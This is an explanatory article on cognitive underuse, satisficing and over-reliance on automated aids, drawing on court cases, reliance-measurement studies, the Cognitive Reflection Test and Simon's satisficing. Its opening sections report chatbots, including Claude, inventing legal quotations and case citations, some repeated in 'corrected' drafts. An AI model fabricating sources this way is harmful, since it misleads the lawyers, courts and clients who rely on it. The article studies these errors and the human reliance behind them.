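# Cognitive underuse, satisficing and overreliance on automated aids in human decision-making

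## What it means to think too little, settle for enough and rely too much

People often reason less than they can. They accept an answer because it seems good enough, and they may adopt a machine's answer even when they have the means to reject it. Psychologists, economists, engineers and computer scientists have studied parts of this behaviour, mostly under different names, and they disagree about how much of it is a fault. The research covers everyday shortcuts in judgement, pilots watching instruments, and people asking chatbots for legal or medical advice.

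A Louisiana court case shows this behaviour clearly. A lawyer in a personal injury suit used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to write a brief. His law clerk read the draft and found quotations that Claude had made up. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the new version without reading it, though it contained more fabrications. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) reprints the order in which the judge fined him $1,000 and called his trust in the second draft "difficult to fathom". The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports seven false or misrepresented quotations and says the lawyer had believed the output was accurate.

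He could have caught them, since his clerk had just caught others of the same kind and lawyers routinely look up quotations. It is harder to say why he did not, and the word we choose for the lapse can easily imply a cause.

### The terms

Cognitive underuse means reasoning less, or less carefully, than one can on the task at hand. The standard is the person's own ability, so a bad answer alone is not evidence of underuse.

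Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means choosing the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The standard for "good enough" is called the aspiration level. Someone who takes the first flat under a certain rent and within half an hour of work is satisficing, but may have thought hard about where to set the rent. So satisficing need not involve cognitive underuse. When it goes wrong, the problem may be the standard. For example, "reads like a competent brief" is a much easier standard to meet than "every quotation exists".

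Automation bias means using an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It can lead to a commission error, in which a person acts on the aid's wrong advice, as the Louisiana lawyer did. It can also lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, such as a misspelling that a spell-checker failed to underline.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe conduct. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, separate them from trust, which is a state of mind, because a person may distrust a tool and still use it to save time. They also describe over-reliance as typically unintentional and trace it to misplaced trust or expectations, which makes part of the explanation part of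 the term's meaning. But a person may skip a check on purpose, having decided it isn't worth the effort, and then accept a wrong answer. It seems safer to use the term only for the conduct and leave the cause open.

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the available information allows. Someone who follows a weather forecast that is right nine days in ten will get wet on the tenth. In hindsight, that day counts as over-reliance, but following the forecast was reasonable given what the person knew.

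### Four causes of the same unchecked answer

Suppose a lawyer files a brief that cites a case which does not exist. From outside, at least four different causes look the same.

The lawyer may have been unable to tell by reasoning alone whether the citation existed. Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court documents containing material invented by AI, told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that no lawyer knows all past cases, so the only way to find out whether a citation exists is to check it. Someone with no access to case law is unable to check, and this inability falls outside cognitive underuse. A lawyer with a legal database can check, but doing so has a verification cost, meaning the time and effort needed to learn whether a piece of advice is right.

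A lawyer may also make no attempt to check citations. In a trademark dispute in New York, a federal judge found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes how counsel ran that brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the court demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation. The court warned him, and he then filed a reply brief with one more. The judge concluded that he knew the citations were bad or consciously avoided finding out, and entered default judgment against his client.

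A lawyer may also judge that the effort is not worth it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026) reports that an Oregon lawyer fined $10,000 by an appeal court said he had been seriously ill, had used up his extensions, and had left some of the research to staff without verifying the citations himself. He did not claim to have weighed the effort of checking against the risk, and the court did not accept everything he said as fact. But a person who is ill and facing a deadline might make that calculation and get it wrong.

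The remaining possibility is that a person doesn't notice that anything needs checking. Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026) reports that a lawyer testified she did not know AI could invent sources. The judge did not accept ignorance as an excuse, but if the testimony was true, the lawyer never faced a choice about whether to make the effort to check.

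The Louisiana lawyer is hard to classify. His clerk had shown him that the tool invented quotations. He believed the second draft was accurate, so he may have seen nothing left to check, though the belief may also have been convenient.

One way to tell the causes apart is to change the conditions and watch what people do. Training or easier questions should help those who cannot work out the answer. A well-timed cue should help those who did not notice. Raising the stakes or making checking easier should lead those who had judged it not worthwhile to check more. These last two changes should have less effect on people who avoid thinking out of habit, but this difference is hard to detect in practice because habits respond to incentives too.

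Noticing a conflict and thinking about it may still not be enough. In 2023, a facial recognition system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched a visitor to a man the casino had banned. The visitor's driver's licence had his photograph but a different name. The police officer who responded phoned his sergeant about the discrepancy, then arrested the visitor anyway. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, which rests partly on claims in the visitor's lawsuit, says the officer suspected a conspiracy with someone at the state's motor vehicle department. If so, he did think about the conflict, but he trusted the match so much that he explained away the licence, and more thinking might not have prevented the mistake.

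### Answer, advice, answer

Most laboratory studies use the same two-stage design. A participant answers a question, such as whether a bank should approve a loan, then sees an aid's recommendation and either keeps or changes the answer. The researchers know the correct answer, so they know when the aid is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found this design in 20 of them. Four experiments showed the advice together with the question, and some of these used both designs.

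The two-stage design is useful because the first answer shows whether the person was right before the advice arrived. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible outcomes when only the person or only the aid is right. If the person was right and the aid wrong, keeping the answer is correct self-reliance and changing it is over-reliance. If the person was wrong and the aid right, changing the answer is correct AI reliance and keeping it is incorrect self-reliance. When the first answer and the advice agree, the final answer doesn't measure reliance, because the person had nothing to choose between.

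The design shows much less about effort. A participant who switches to a wrong answer may have given up at once, or may have thought for a long time and found the advice persuasive. One who keeps a right answer may have checked it or may just be stubborn. A more basic problem is that asking for a first answer makes everyone do some thinking before the advice appears. Designers use this step as a remedy, called cognitive forcing. The two-stage experiment therefore partly removes the behaviour that worries people most, asking the machine before having any view of one's own.

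Showing the advice at once is closer to ordinary use of a chatbot, and it lets people skip the thinking altogether. But when a final answer matches the advice, researchers cannot tell whether the person deferred to it or would have given that answer anyway. A comparison group working without the aid can show how much the advice shifts answers on average, but not whose answers it changed. To learn about effort, researchers using either design have to record how long people take, check whether they open the source material, test whether they can solve the same problem unaided, or pay more for right answers and see what changes. Who takes part also matters. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, most of them crowd workers doing online tasks for pay, who may have had little reason to care about the answer.

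### One hundred cases

In an invented example of reliance, a person and an aid each answer the same 100 questions, which have two possible answers. Both are right in 60 cases, only the aid is right in 20, only the person is right in 10, and neither is right in 10. The person then sees the aid's answers and may change their own. They switch to the aid's answer in 16 of the 20 cases where only the aid was right, and in 7 of the 10 where only they were right.

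| Right at the start | Cases | Right if never following | Right if always following | Right with perfect selection | Right for this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the aid | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Only the person | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 79 |

The person gets 70 right alone. Accepting 16 good corrections adds 16 right answers and accepting 7 bad ones removes 7, which leaves 79. Where only one of the two was right, the person accepted 7 of 10 bad corrections, an over-reliance rate of 70%, and refused 4 of 20 good ones, an under-reliance rate of 20%. Despite the high over-reliance rate, they end nine points above their unaided score and one point below the aid's, because there were few bad corrections to accept. To beat the aid, they would have to refuse more bad corrections than good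 ones, but they refused 3 bad and 4 good.

Reducing over-reliance does not necessarily improve the score. Suppose the same person becomes suspicious of every correction and accepts only 8 good ones and 3 bad ones. Over-reliance falls from 70% to 30%, but the score also falls, from 79 to 75.

The person has little ability to tell good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the level of reliance as the probability of choosing the aid's answer when it differs from the human one. Here that is 23 out of 30, or 77%, compared with 67% for someone who selects perfectly. A person who accepted 77% of the differing answers at random would average about 77.7 correct answers, so this person's judgement about which advice to take has added little more than one.

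The score also counts every mistake equally. If an error the aid introduces does three times the harm of one it removes, the 7 bad acceptances outweigh the 16 good ones, and the person would have done better alone.

Published rates also need care because researchers divide by different things, so the same behaviour can produce very different rates. The 70% leaves out the ten cases where neither the person nor the advice was right. A common older method counts every wrong final answer given after wrong advice, including those ten, and gives 17 out of 20, or 85%. The formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis divides by all initial disagreements and gives 7 out of 30, or 23%. Dividing by all the cases where the person began with the right answer gives 7 out of 70, or 10%.

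Two recent figures are therefore less comparable than they look. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants correctly overrode wrong advice in about 40% of trials and failed to do so in about 60%. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped, and that the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had begun with the right answer. The studies differ in both their tasks and their denominators, and the 1.7% should be compared with the 10% in the example, not the 70%.

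### Four positions

Researchers explain such results in four main ways. The first is that people are cognitive misers, who avoid mental effort by default whatever their ability, and so accept errors they could have caught. The second, called resource rationality, is that thinking uses limited time and computation, so people who stop early or skip a check are often making good use of both. The third is that people who monitor a machine that is nearly always right stop looking closely, so they miss its rare failures even when they are willing to make the effort. The fourth is that people use good advice too little, especially after seeing an algorithm make a mistake, a pattern psychologists call algorithm aversion.

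The four views differ over the 7 bad corrections accepted and the 4 good ones refused in the 100 cases. If people avoid effort, making them think should reduce the 7. If they are weighing effort against benefit, the 7 should fall when errors matter more or checking gets easier, and otherwise 79 right may be a reasonable result for little work. If attention is the problem, people need something to point out the doubtful cases, and paying them more may do little. If they mostly neglect good advice, real data should show many more refusals like the 4, and a campaign against over-reliance could make matters worse. The views also leave open whether someone who relies on the aid for years would still get 70 right without it.

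## The view that people avoid thinking they could do

Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor made the phrase "cognitive miser" familiar in their 1984 textbook *Social Cognition*. They argued that people have limited mental capacity and save it where they can, for example by judging a stranger by a stereotype instead of by the stranger's behavior. Their argument mixed two ideas, that people take shortcuts because thinking more carefully is too hard and that they do so because it is tiresome.

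The psychologist Keith Stanovich distinguishes the capacity to reason from the disposition to use it. An intelligence test mainly measures capacity, because everyone taking it knows they should try hard. The same people may behave quite differently when an answer comes to mind and nobody has asked them to doubt it. On this account, a very able person can still be a "cognitive miser", someone who tends to avoid effortful thinking.

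The view can explain people's mistakes only if they dislike mental effort enough to avoid it and could get the answer right if they tried. There is good evidence that people dislike mental effort, but much weaker evidence that trying harder would fix their mistakes. Some of the most damaging results for the view come from the man who devised the test its supporters use most.

### The ten-cent ball

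A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, most people say 10 cents, but the correct answer is five cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.00, which is only 90 cents more. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10. This gives x = 0.05, so the ball costs five cents and the bat $1.05.

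The problem suits the miser view because checking the answer takes only one subtraction, which nearly any adult can do without special knowledge. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, combined the problem with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test. One of them asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. The answer is five minutes, but people are tempted to say 100. The other describes a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and asks when it covered half the lake. The answer is day 47, but people are tempted to halve 48.

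Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them university students. They averaged 1.24 right answers out of three. A third got none right and 17% got all three. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 48% had a perfect score, compared with 5% at the University of Toledo, where 64% scored zero.

He also had evidence that people usually think of the wrong answer first. In the margins of the test papers, test-takers had often crossed out 10 cents and written 5 cents, but never the reverse. Those who got the problem wrong also thought it was easier. When he asked what percentage of other people would solve it, those who had answered 10 cents guessed 92%, while those who had answered 5 cents guessed 62%.

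That last result fits poorly with the miser view. A miser, in the ordinary sense, knowingly avoids spending money, but most of the people who answered 10 cents seem not to have noticed that there was more to do. Their behavior can still be called miserly if the habit of not checking saves effort, but the word then covers a failure to notice as well as an unwillingness to work.

Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test correlate at 0.44 with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and at 0.43 with the Wonderlic, a short intelligence test that employers use. So the test partly measures ability. In *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, Maggie Toplak, Richard West and Stanovich conjecture that it also measures a tendency towards miserly processing, which intelligence tests miss. They prefer it to a questionnaire because it records what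 people do instead of what they report about themselves. The test has become a standard tool, and Shaw and Nave have since used it to study people who can consult a chatbot while answering. But part of what the test measures beyond intelligence could be ease with numbers, and a score alone cannot show that anyone avoided effort.

### Choosing the easier deck

To show that people avoid thinking, a researcher has to offer them a choice between more and less mental work and see which they pick. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, pointed out that psychologists had assumed for decades that people would choose less mental work, without testing this directly.

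In their first experiment, 43 people chose 500 times between two decks of cards on a screen. Every card had a coloured number. If the number was blue, the participant said whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. Both judgements are easy, but switching between them takes some effort. The colour matched that of the previous card 90% of the time in one deck but only 10% in the other, so nearly every card in the second deck required a switch. The researchers told participants that they could use either deck and did not mention the difference.

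On average, people took the easier deck 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 favoured it. Kool and colleagues then considered other explanations. Participants could not have been trying to leave early, because they believed the session would last an hour whatever they did. Avoiding mistakes did not explain the preference either, since the 14 people who made errors at a higher rate on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. Twelve people said they had not noticed that one deck switched more, even after hearing about it, and they still chose the easier one 71% of the time.

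The average error rate was below 3% on both decks, so these people could do the work but preferred not to. A later study of about 800 people, *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, found almost the same preference, with participants choosing the easier option 65% of the time. People with higher IQs avoided the harder option slightly more, which fits Stanovich's point that able people can be misers. But this also suggests that the card task and the bat-and-ball problem measure different things, because abler people made fewer mistakes in Frederick's data. If people gave the ten-cent answer mainly because they prefer easy work, abler people should give it more often, unless their skill more than made up for their reluctance.

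How strongly people prefer less effort depends on the tasks. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, 92% of participants mostly avoided a task of judging quantities when they could follow a colour cue instead. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* took account of each person's skill and offered two fairly similar levels of difficulty. Participants were largely indifferent between them, and some preferred the harder one.

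People may avoid mental effort because it feels bad. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) pooled 170 studies to investigate this. Simply Psychology's *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Association Between Mental Effort and Negative Affect* puts the total at 358 tasks and 4,670 people, and reports a strong association between mental effort and unpleasant feeling across many kinds of people and tasks. This association does not establish that effort causes the feeling, since people also tend to fail at tasks that need a lot of effort, and failing is unpleasant too. David and colleagues accept that people sometimes seek out demanding activities, and propose that the value of an activity can outweigh its unpleasantness. Still, given the number of tasks that show this association, it seems safe to say that mental effort usually feels unpleasant.

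So people do tend to avoid mental effort, but doing so in Kool's experiment was not a mistake, because the harder deck offered no extra reward. *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, which studied people picking a film to watch, treats saving effort as a reasonable trade-off between effort and benefit. To support the miser view, researchers have to show that people make mistakes they would have avoided with more effort.

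### A month's income for a right answer

An obvious way to get people to put in more effort is to pay them. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tried this with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions for a flat fee, then two of a different kind with a bonus for a right answer. The researchers randomly assigned each student a bonus of either about $1.30, which is normal for a laboratory experiment, or about $130, which was more than the median student's monthly income.

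The students worked on problems involving four well-known sources of error. Two of the problems, the bat and ball and a version of the widget problem, tested reflection.

Another was neglect of base rates. The students read that 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, that the test detects 80% of cancers, and that it wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. They then had to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, while about 95 of the 990 healthy women also test positive. The chance is therefore 8 in 103, or about 7.8%. Most people give a far higher answer because they ignore how rare the disease is. A second version gave the same kind of information in counts of people, with a diagram.

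The students also had to test a rule by turning over cards. In the abstract version, a friend claimed that every card with an even number on one side was green on the other, and the visible sides showed 3, 8, green and brown. The cards to turn were the 8 and the brown one, since only an even number paired with brown would break the rule. In the familiar version, the rule was that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 18, and each card showed either the drink or the age of one of four people in a bar.

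The remaining error was anchoring, the pull that an irrelevant number has on an estimate.

| Task | Extra time with the large bonus | Right with the normal bonus | Change with the large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection problems | 35% | 38% | +9.9 points |
| Base rates, as percentages | 47% | 11% | −2.7 points |
| Base rates, as counts | 52% | 25% | +7.5 points |
| Card rule, abstract | 30% | 19% | −4.8 points |
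| Card rule, drinking age | 28% | 59% | +2.8 points |

The large bonus clearly made people work harder, with response times rising by 39% overall, but accuracy hardly changed. Only the gain on the reflection problems was statistically significant, and most answers to those were still wrong. Anchoring did not decrease either. The sample was large enough to rule out gains of more than 4 points on the percentage version of the base-rate problem and 3 points on the abstract card problem.

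The results surprised researchers in the field. Enke and colleagues asked 68 forecasters, most of them researchers, to predict them. On average, the forecasters expected performance to improve by a quarter when the normal bonus replaced the flat fee, and by another quarter when the large bonus replaced the normal one.

Enke and colleagues think the students often lacked the right way of looking at the problem, and that more effort did not supply it. Among students working for the same pay, an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one more percentage point of accuracy. The reflection problems were the exception because they are easy once a person resists the first answer. On the base-rate problem, someone who doesn't know that healthy women with positive results belong in the sum can think for seven minutes without getting any closer to the answer.

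A defender of the miser view could point out that a 39% increase in time is small for a hundredfold increase in pay, and the students may indeed still have been holding back. Enke and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the students found further effort too demanding, thought it would not help, or were already sure they were right. Their reported confidence was high and barely changed with the bonus. But if a month's income does not bring out the missing effort, little in ordinary life will, and the claim that people could have done better by trying becomes hard to test.

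### Nearly giving the answer away

Money may fail because people don't know where to direct the extra effort. A more direct method is to tell them that their answer is wrong. Andrew Meyer and Frederick did this with the bat-and-ball problem in a 2023 paper. In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, the reasoning researcher Nick Byrd puts the paper's total at 59 studies and more than 73,000 participants.

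The experiments in *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) began with warnings. Without help, 13% of people solved the problem, compared with 23% when the page added "Be careful! Many people miss this problem". The effects of other warnings ranged from a decrease of 9 percentage points to an increase of 17.

In another eight experiments, with 7,766 people, the researchers told participants that 10 cents was not the answer. Some saw this hint next to the blank, and others saw it after answering and could then change their answers. Either way, the proportion who got it right rose by roughly 16 to 23 percentage points, but many people, and in some studies most, still got it wrong.

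Meyer and Frederick divide people who first answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem into two groups. The "careless" correct themselves once they learn that they are wrong, while the "hopeless" still cannot or will not work out the right answer. The careless fit the miser view, because they had the ability and needed only a reason to use it. They are a sizable minority of those who get the problem wrong.

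*The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) reprints two versions of the bat-and-ball problem, with the prices changed to $110 and $100. In one, people were asked to consider whether the answer could be $5, and only 31% got it right. In the other, people were told that the answer was $5 and asked to enter the number 5, but 23% entered something else.

That 23% is weak evidence about reasoning, because copying a number requires none. Many of these people probably had not read to the end of the question, or did not care. Defenders of the miser view could point to this carelessness, because if many people in a survey are barely reading, the "hopeless" group will include some who could have solved the problem. Better-motivated participants would help to settle this. The nearest comparison is Enke's students, whose answers to the reflection problems were still wrong about half the time with a month's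 income at stake.

Another experiment is harder to dismiss. According to CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*, which quotes Meyer, the researchers told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball cost $10, and asked whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone said yes. A second group first solved the bat-and-ball problem, and most arrived at those same prices. Asked the same question, three-quarters of those who had produced the wrong prices defended them, arguing that $100 and $10 do differ by $100.

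Everyone in the second group could presumably subtract 10 from 100, and the question directed them to that subtraction. They got it wrong because they had already committed themselves to an answer that required the difference to be $100. Since they did the check but got it wrong, neither "unused capacity" nor "missing ability" quite describes them. Asking people to look over their own work may therefore achieve little, while someone new to the figures would see the mistake at once.

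### Knowledge, intuition and temperament

Critics of the miser view object that some people lack the necessary mathematical skill. Frederick accepted from the start that such skill, along with reading comprehension, helps with his test. When Byrd and a colleague compared reflection tests with people's moral decisions, the mathematical reflection tests gave the same pattern as an ordinary maths test, but the logic-based ones did not. A low score on Frederick's test may therefore reflect weak arithmetic as much as a reluctance to think.

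Meyer and Frederick reply that the hint separates a lack of mathematical ability from other causes of error. Someone who switches from 10 cents to 5 after a hint could do the mathematics all along, so their first answer must have been wrong for another reason. This is a good argument about the careless group, but it doesn't explain why the larger group, who do not switch, got the answer wrong.

Frederick's comparison with another shopping problem also shows that arithmetic is only part of the trouble. A banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. People miss the bat-and-ball problem far more often than this one, although the algebra is the same and the bat-and-ball numbers are easier. Frederick's explanation is that the banana problem prompts people to calculate. Another likely reason is that the quick subtraction gives 24 cents for the bagel,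 which would leave only 13 cents for the banana, the more expensive item. Meyer and Frederick found a similar effect when they reduced the price difference between the bat and the ball. People slowed down, and the share who solved the problem rose from 14% to 57%. Meyer told CUHK Business School that the only way they found to stop the error was to change the question so that the easy calculation gave an implausible result.

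Another objection concerns people who get the answer right. On the miser view, they notice that their first answer is wrong and correct it with effort. Many psychologists describe this as slow, deliberate thinking ("System 2") overruling fast, automatic thinking ("System 1"). Bence Bago and Wim De Neys dispute this account in *The Smart System 1* (2019), which reports seven studies. They asked people for a first answer under time pressure, while another task occupied their minds, and then let them think and answer again. Many of those who were right at the end had been right at the beginning, when they had little chance to deliberate. Better intuition may therefore separate them from the people who say 10 cents, and a quick answer need not be a sign of underuse.

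Meyer doubts that this is common. He points out that participants saw several versions of the problem and that many of the "intuitive" right answers came on later ones, when people may have been applying a method they had already worked out. He also notes that time pressure greatly reduces the number who solve the problem, which should not happen if most solvers need no time. Byrd has recorded people thinking aloud, and puts the rate of right answers given without reflection at 20% to 80%, with the higher figures coming from the bat-and-ball problem. Both sides agree that some people get it right without deliberating, but they disagree about how many do and whether practice explains it.

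People also differ in how much they like thinking. Psychologists measure this with a questionnaire on "need for cognition", in which people rate how much they agree with statements such as one about enjoying abstract thinking. If some people enjoy mental effort, then not everyone avoids it by default. Seven of Kool's 43 participants did not favour the easier deck, and *Unraveling the influence of task designs and intrinsic motivation in effort-based decision-making* uses separate models for people who conserve effort and people who look for a challenge.

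This weakens the miser view only slightly, because the view is about what people tend to do and can allow for exceptions. A more serious problem is that the questionnaire is a poor predictor of scores on Frederick's test. If disposition were the main reason people fail the test, those who like thinking should do much better on it. But need for cognition has a correlation of only 0.22 with scores, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in them, compared with about 19% for the SAT. Stanovich and his colleagues would answer that people describe their own habits badly, which is why they prefer a test of performance. They may be right, but this leaves the test as the main evidence for the disposition it is supposed to measure.

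### How much ability goes unused

The two sets of experiments give a rough estimate of how many errors people could avoid by thinking more. With the normal bonus, 62% of the Nairobi students' answers to the reflection problems were wrong. The large bonus cut this by about 10 points, or one error in six. Given the statistical uncertainty, the reduction could be as large as 18 points, or nearly three errors in ten. Telling people that 10 cents is wrong prevents somewhat more errors. If 87% miss the problem without help, as in the group that received no warning, a gain of 16 to 23 points means that between a fifth and a quarter of them could solve it once they knew 10 cents was wrong.

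These cases favour the miser view most, because the answer is easy to check and the main obstacle is the first answer that comes to mind. On the abstract card problem and the percentage version of the base-rate problem, extra effort corrected less than 5% of the errors, even on the highest estimate that Enke's data allow.

The other errors need not all come from missing ability. The Nairobi students who did the card problems did both versions, one after the other and for the same pay. With the normal bonus, 19% solved the abstract version and 59% solved the one about drinking age, although the logic is identical. Changing the setting raised the success rate by 40 percentage points, while multiplying the reward by 100 had no measurable effect. Enke and colleagues note that some of the gap may come from a specific ability to detect cheating rather than from general logic. But many of the students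 who failed the abstract problem could evidently reason through the same structure when it was about drinking age. They had an ability that they could not apply to the abstract version, and trying harder did not help them apply it.

All of this evidence comes from puzzles, where trying harder means thinking for longer and may lead nowhere. Many real checks are more mechanical. Looking up a legal citation, for example, takes no insight and nearly always settles the matter. For such checks, effort improves accuracy much more reliably than it did in Nairobi, so unused capacity could account for a much larger share of the errors. Neither the stakes experiment nor the hints involved a check of this kind.

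## The view that stopping early is usually sensible

A student who gives up on a hard puzzle after three minutes may be making a good decision. Another ten minutes would probably not improve the answer, and the student could spend them on something else. Many economists and psychologists think much apparent laziness is sensible in the same way. They accept that people stop thinking early, but they ask whether further thought would have helped enough to justify the time and effort.

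The idea owes most to Herbert Simon. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) traced it to a puzzle he met in the 1930s while studying how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. The school board and the public works department managed them jointly, and their heads seemed to agree on the aims but kept arguing over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervisors. According to the economics textbooks, they should have moved money from one use to the other until an extra dollar did equal good in both. Simon concluded that they couldn't, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either.

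### Good enough, then stop

According to Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), a perfectly rational chooser must know what could follow from each option, put a value on every possible outcome and, to maximise the average result, know how likely each outcome is. Simon saw no evidence that people make these calculations in situations of any complexity, or that they could. In the middle of a chess game, for example, the next sixteen moves can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. When Simon analysed two such positions by looking only for clearly winning lines, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each.

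A chess player who does this is looking for a good move instead of the best one. Simon's general procedure works in the same way:

1. Set an aspiration level. If several things matter, set one for each.
2. Examine the options one at a time, in whatever order they come.
3. Take the first option that meets every level, and stop.
4. If good options turn up easily, raise the level. If they don't, lower it or look for options you had not considered.

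Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can use this procedure without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. The final step keeps the search from going on forever, because repeated failure lowers the standard until something meets it. Simon thought that more persistent people would respond to failure mainly by widening the search, and others mainly by lowering their standards.

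One objection is that some satisfactory options are better than others. If a seller will take $15,000 for a house, $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, but any sensible person prefers $25,000. Simon replied, in part, that offers often come one at a time and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next, so a seller offered $16,000 does not know whether an offer of $25,000 will follow.

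In a companion paper of 1956, Simon examined the chooser's environment. He imagined a simple organism that wanders until it sees food. It does not need to compare every route if food is common enough and it can store enough energy to last between meals. So whether a crude rule is good enough depends partly on the environment.

### The best place to stop

Mathematicians have a more exact answer to the question of when to stop, called optimal stopping. Suppose each option is worth between 0 and 100 points, with every value equally likely, and each look costs 2 points. You can keep looking for as long as you like and keep the best option found so far. If that option is worth r, the next one beats it with probability (100 − r)/100, and when it does, it beats it by (100 − r)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain from another look, (100 − r)²/200. You should stop once this gain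 no longer exceeds the cost:

(100 − r)²/200 = 2, so (100 − r)² = 400 and r = 80.

The best policy is therefore to take the first option worth 80 or more. The table compares it with other cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Average number of looks | Average value accepted | Cost of looking | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 4 | 71 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| 70 | 3.3 | 85 | 6.7 | 78.3 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
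| 90 | 10 | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 40 | 57.5 |

Simon did not regard this calculation as satisficing, even though the searcher takes the first option above a line. To set that line at 80, the searcher has to know what each look costs and how the values of unseen options are spread, and Simon argued that people generally know neither.

In an appendix, Simon worked out the lowest offer the house seller should accept, which on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day, again between 0 and 100, waiting is free, and the seller must take whatever comes on the last day. That last offer will average 50, so on the day before the seller should refuse anything under 50, and on the day before that anything under 62.5. Simon pointed out that a real seller would need nearly complete information about future offers to do this. He expected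 the seller to start with a high price and adjust it as offers came in, without calculating any probabilities.

Florian Artinger and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer studied 628 used-car dealers and found that 97% used some form of satisficing. Most priced a car in the middle of the range for similar cars, then cut the price by about 3% if the car had not sold after about 24 days.

In 1961 the economist George Stigler published an influential theory of search, with the purchase of a used car as his example. His buyer keeps looking until the cost of another look equals the expected return. Simon objected that the buyer would have to estimate these costs and returns in a situation already too complex to work out fully. But he allowed that aspiration levels, adjusted over a long time, might end up where the optimal calculation would put them. They may not need to get very close, since any cut-off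 between 60 and 90 in the table gives at least 75 of the 80 points available. A standard that is far too high does worse than one that is far too low, so a person who is unsure has some reason to settle early.

### Up to forty sums in words

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested whether people search this way by giving 22 students at New York University lists of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money. Each amount was written in words as a sum with three or seven additions and subtractions. The students could take as long as they liked, and the researchers paid them the value of two of their choices, picked at random.

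The students missed the best option almost 38% of the time and lost an average of $3.12 a round, or 17% of the most they could have won. The researchers also estimated the value at which students stopped looking.

| Options in the list | Operations in each sum | Missed the best option | Estimated stopping level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | $10.05 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | $8.41 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | $11.73 |
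| 20 | 7 | 56% | $8.39 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | $16.38 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | $10.39 |

Final choices alone cannot show that someone was satisficing. A student who picks a $9 option may have stopped there, or may have gone through the whole list and got the sums wrong. So in another experiment, with 76 students, the computer paid out whatever option a student had selected at a random moment. This gave students a reason to always select the best option they had found so far, and the researchers could watch them change their minds.

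People who work through a list one item at a time should switch only to more valuable options. Nearly 70% of the students did this in more than 90% of their switches. The students also tended to search until they held an option above a certain value, then stop. A single stopping value for each kind of list matched about 86% of their decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple and 78% when they were complicated, compared with 50% for someone stopping at random. Students who found a high value at once stopped quickly, so they were not simply searching for a fixed time.

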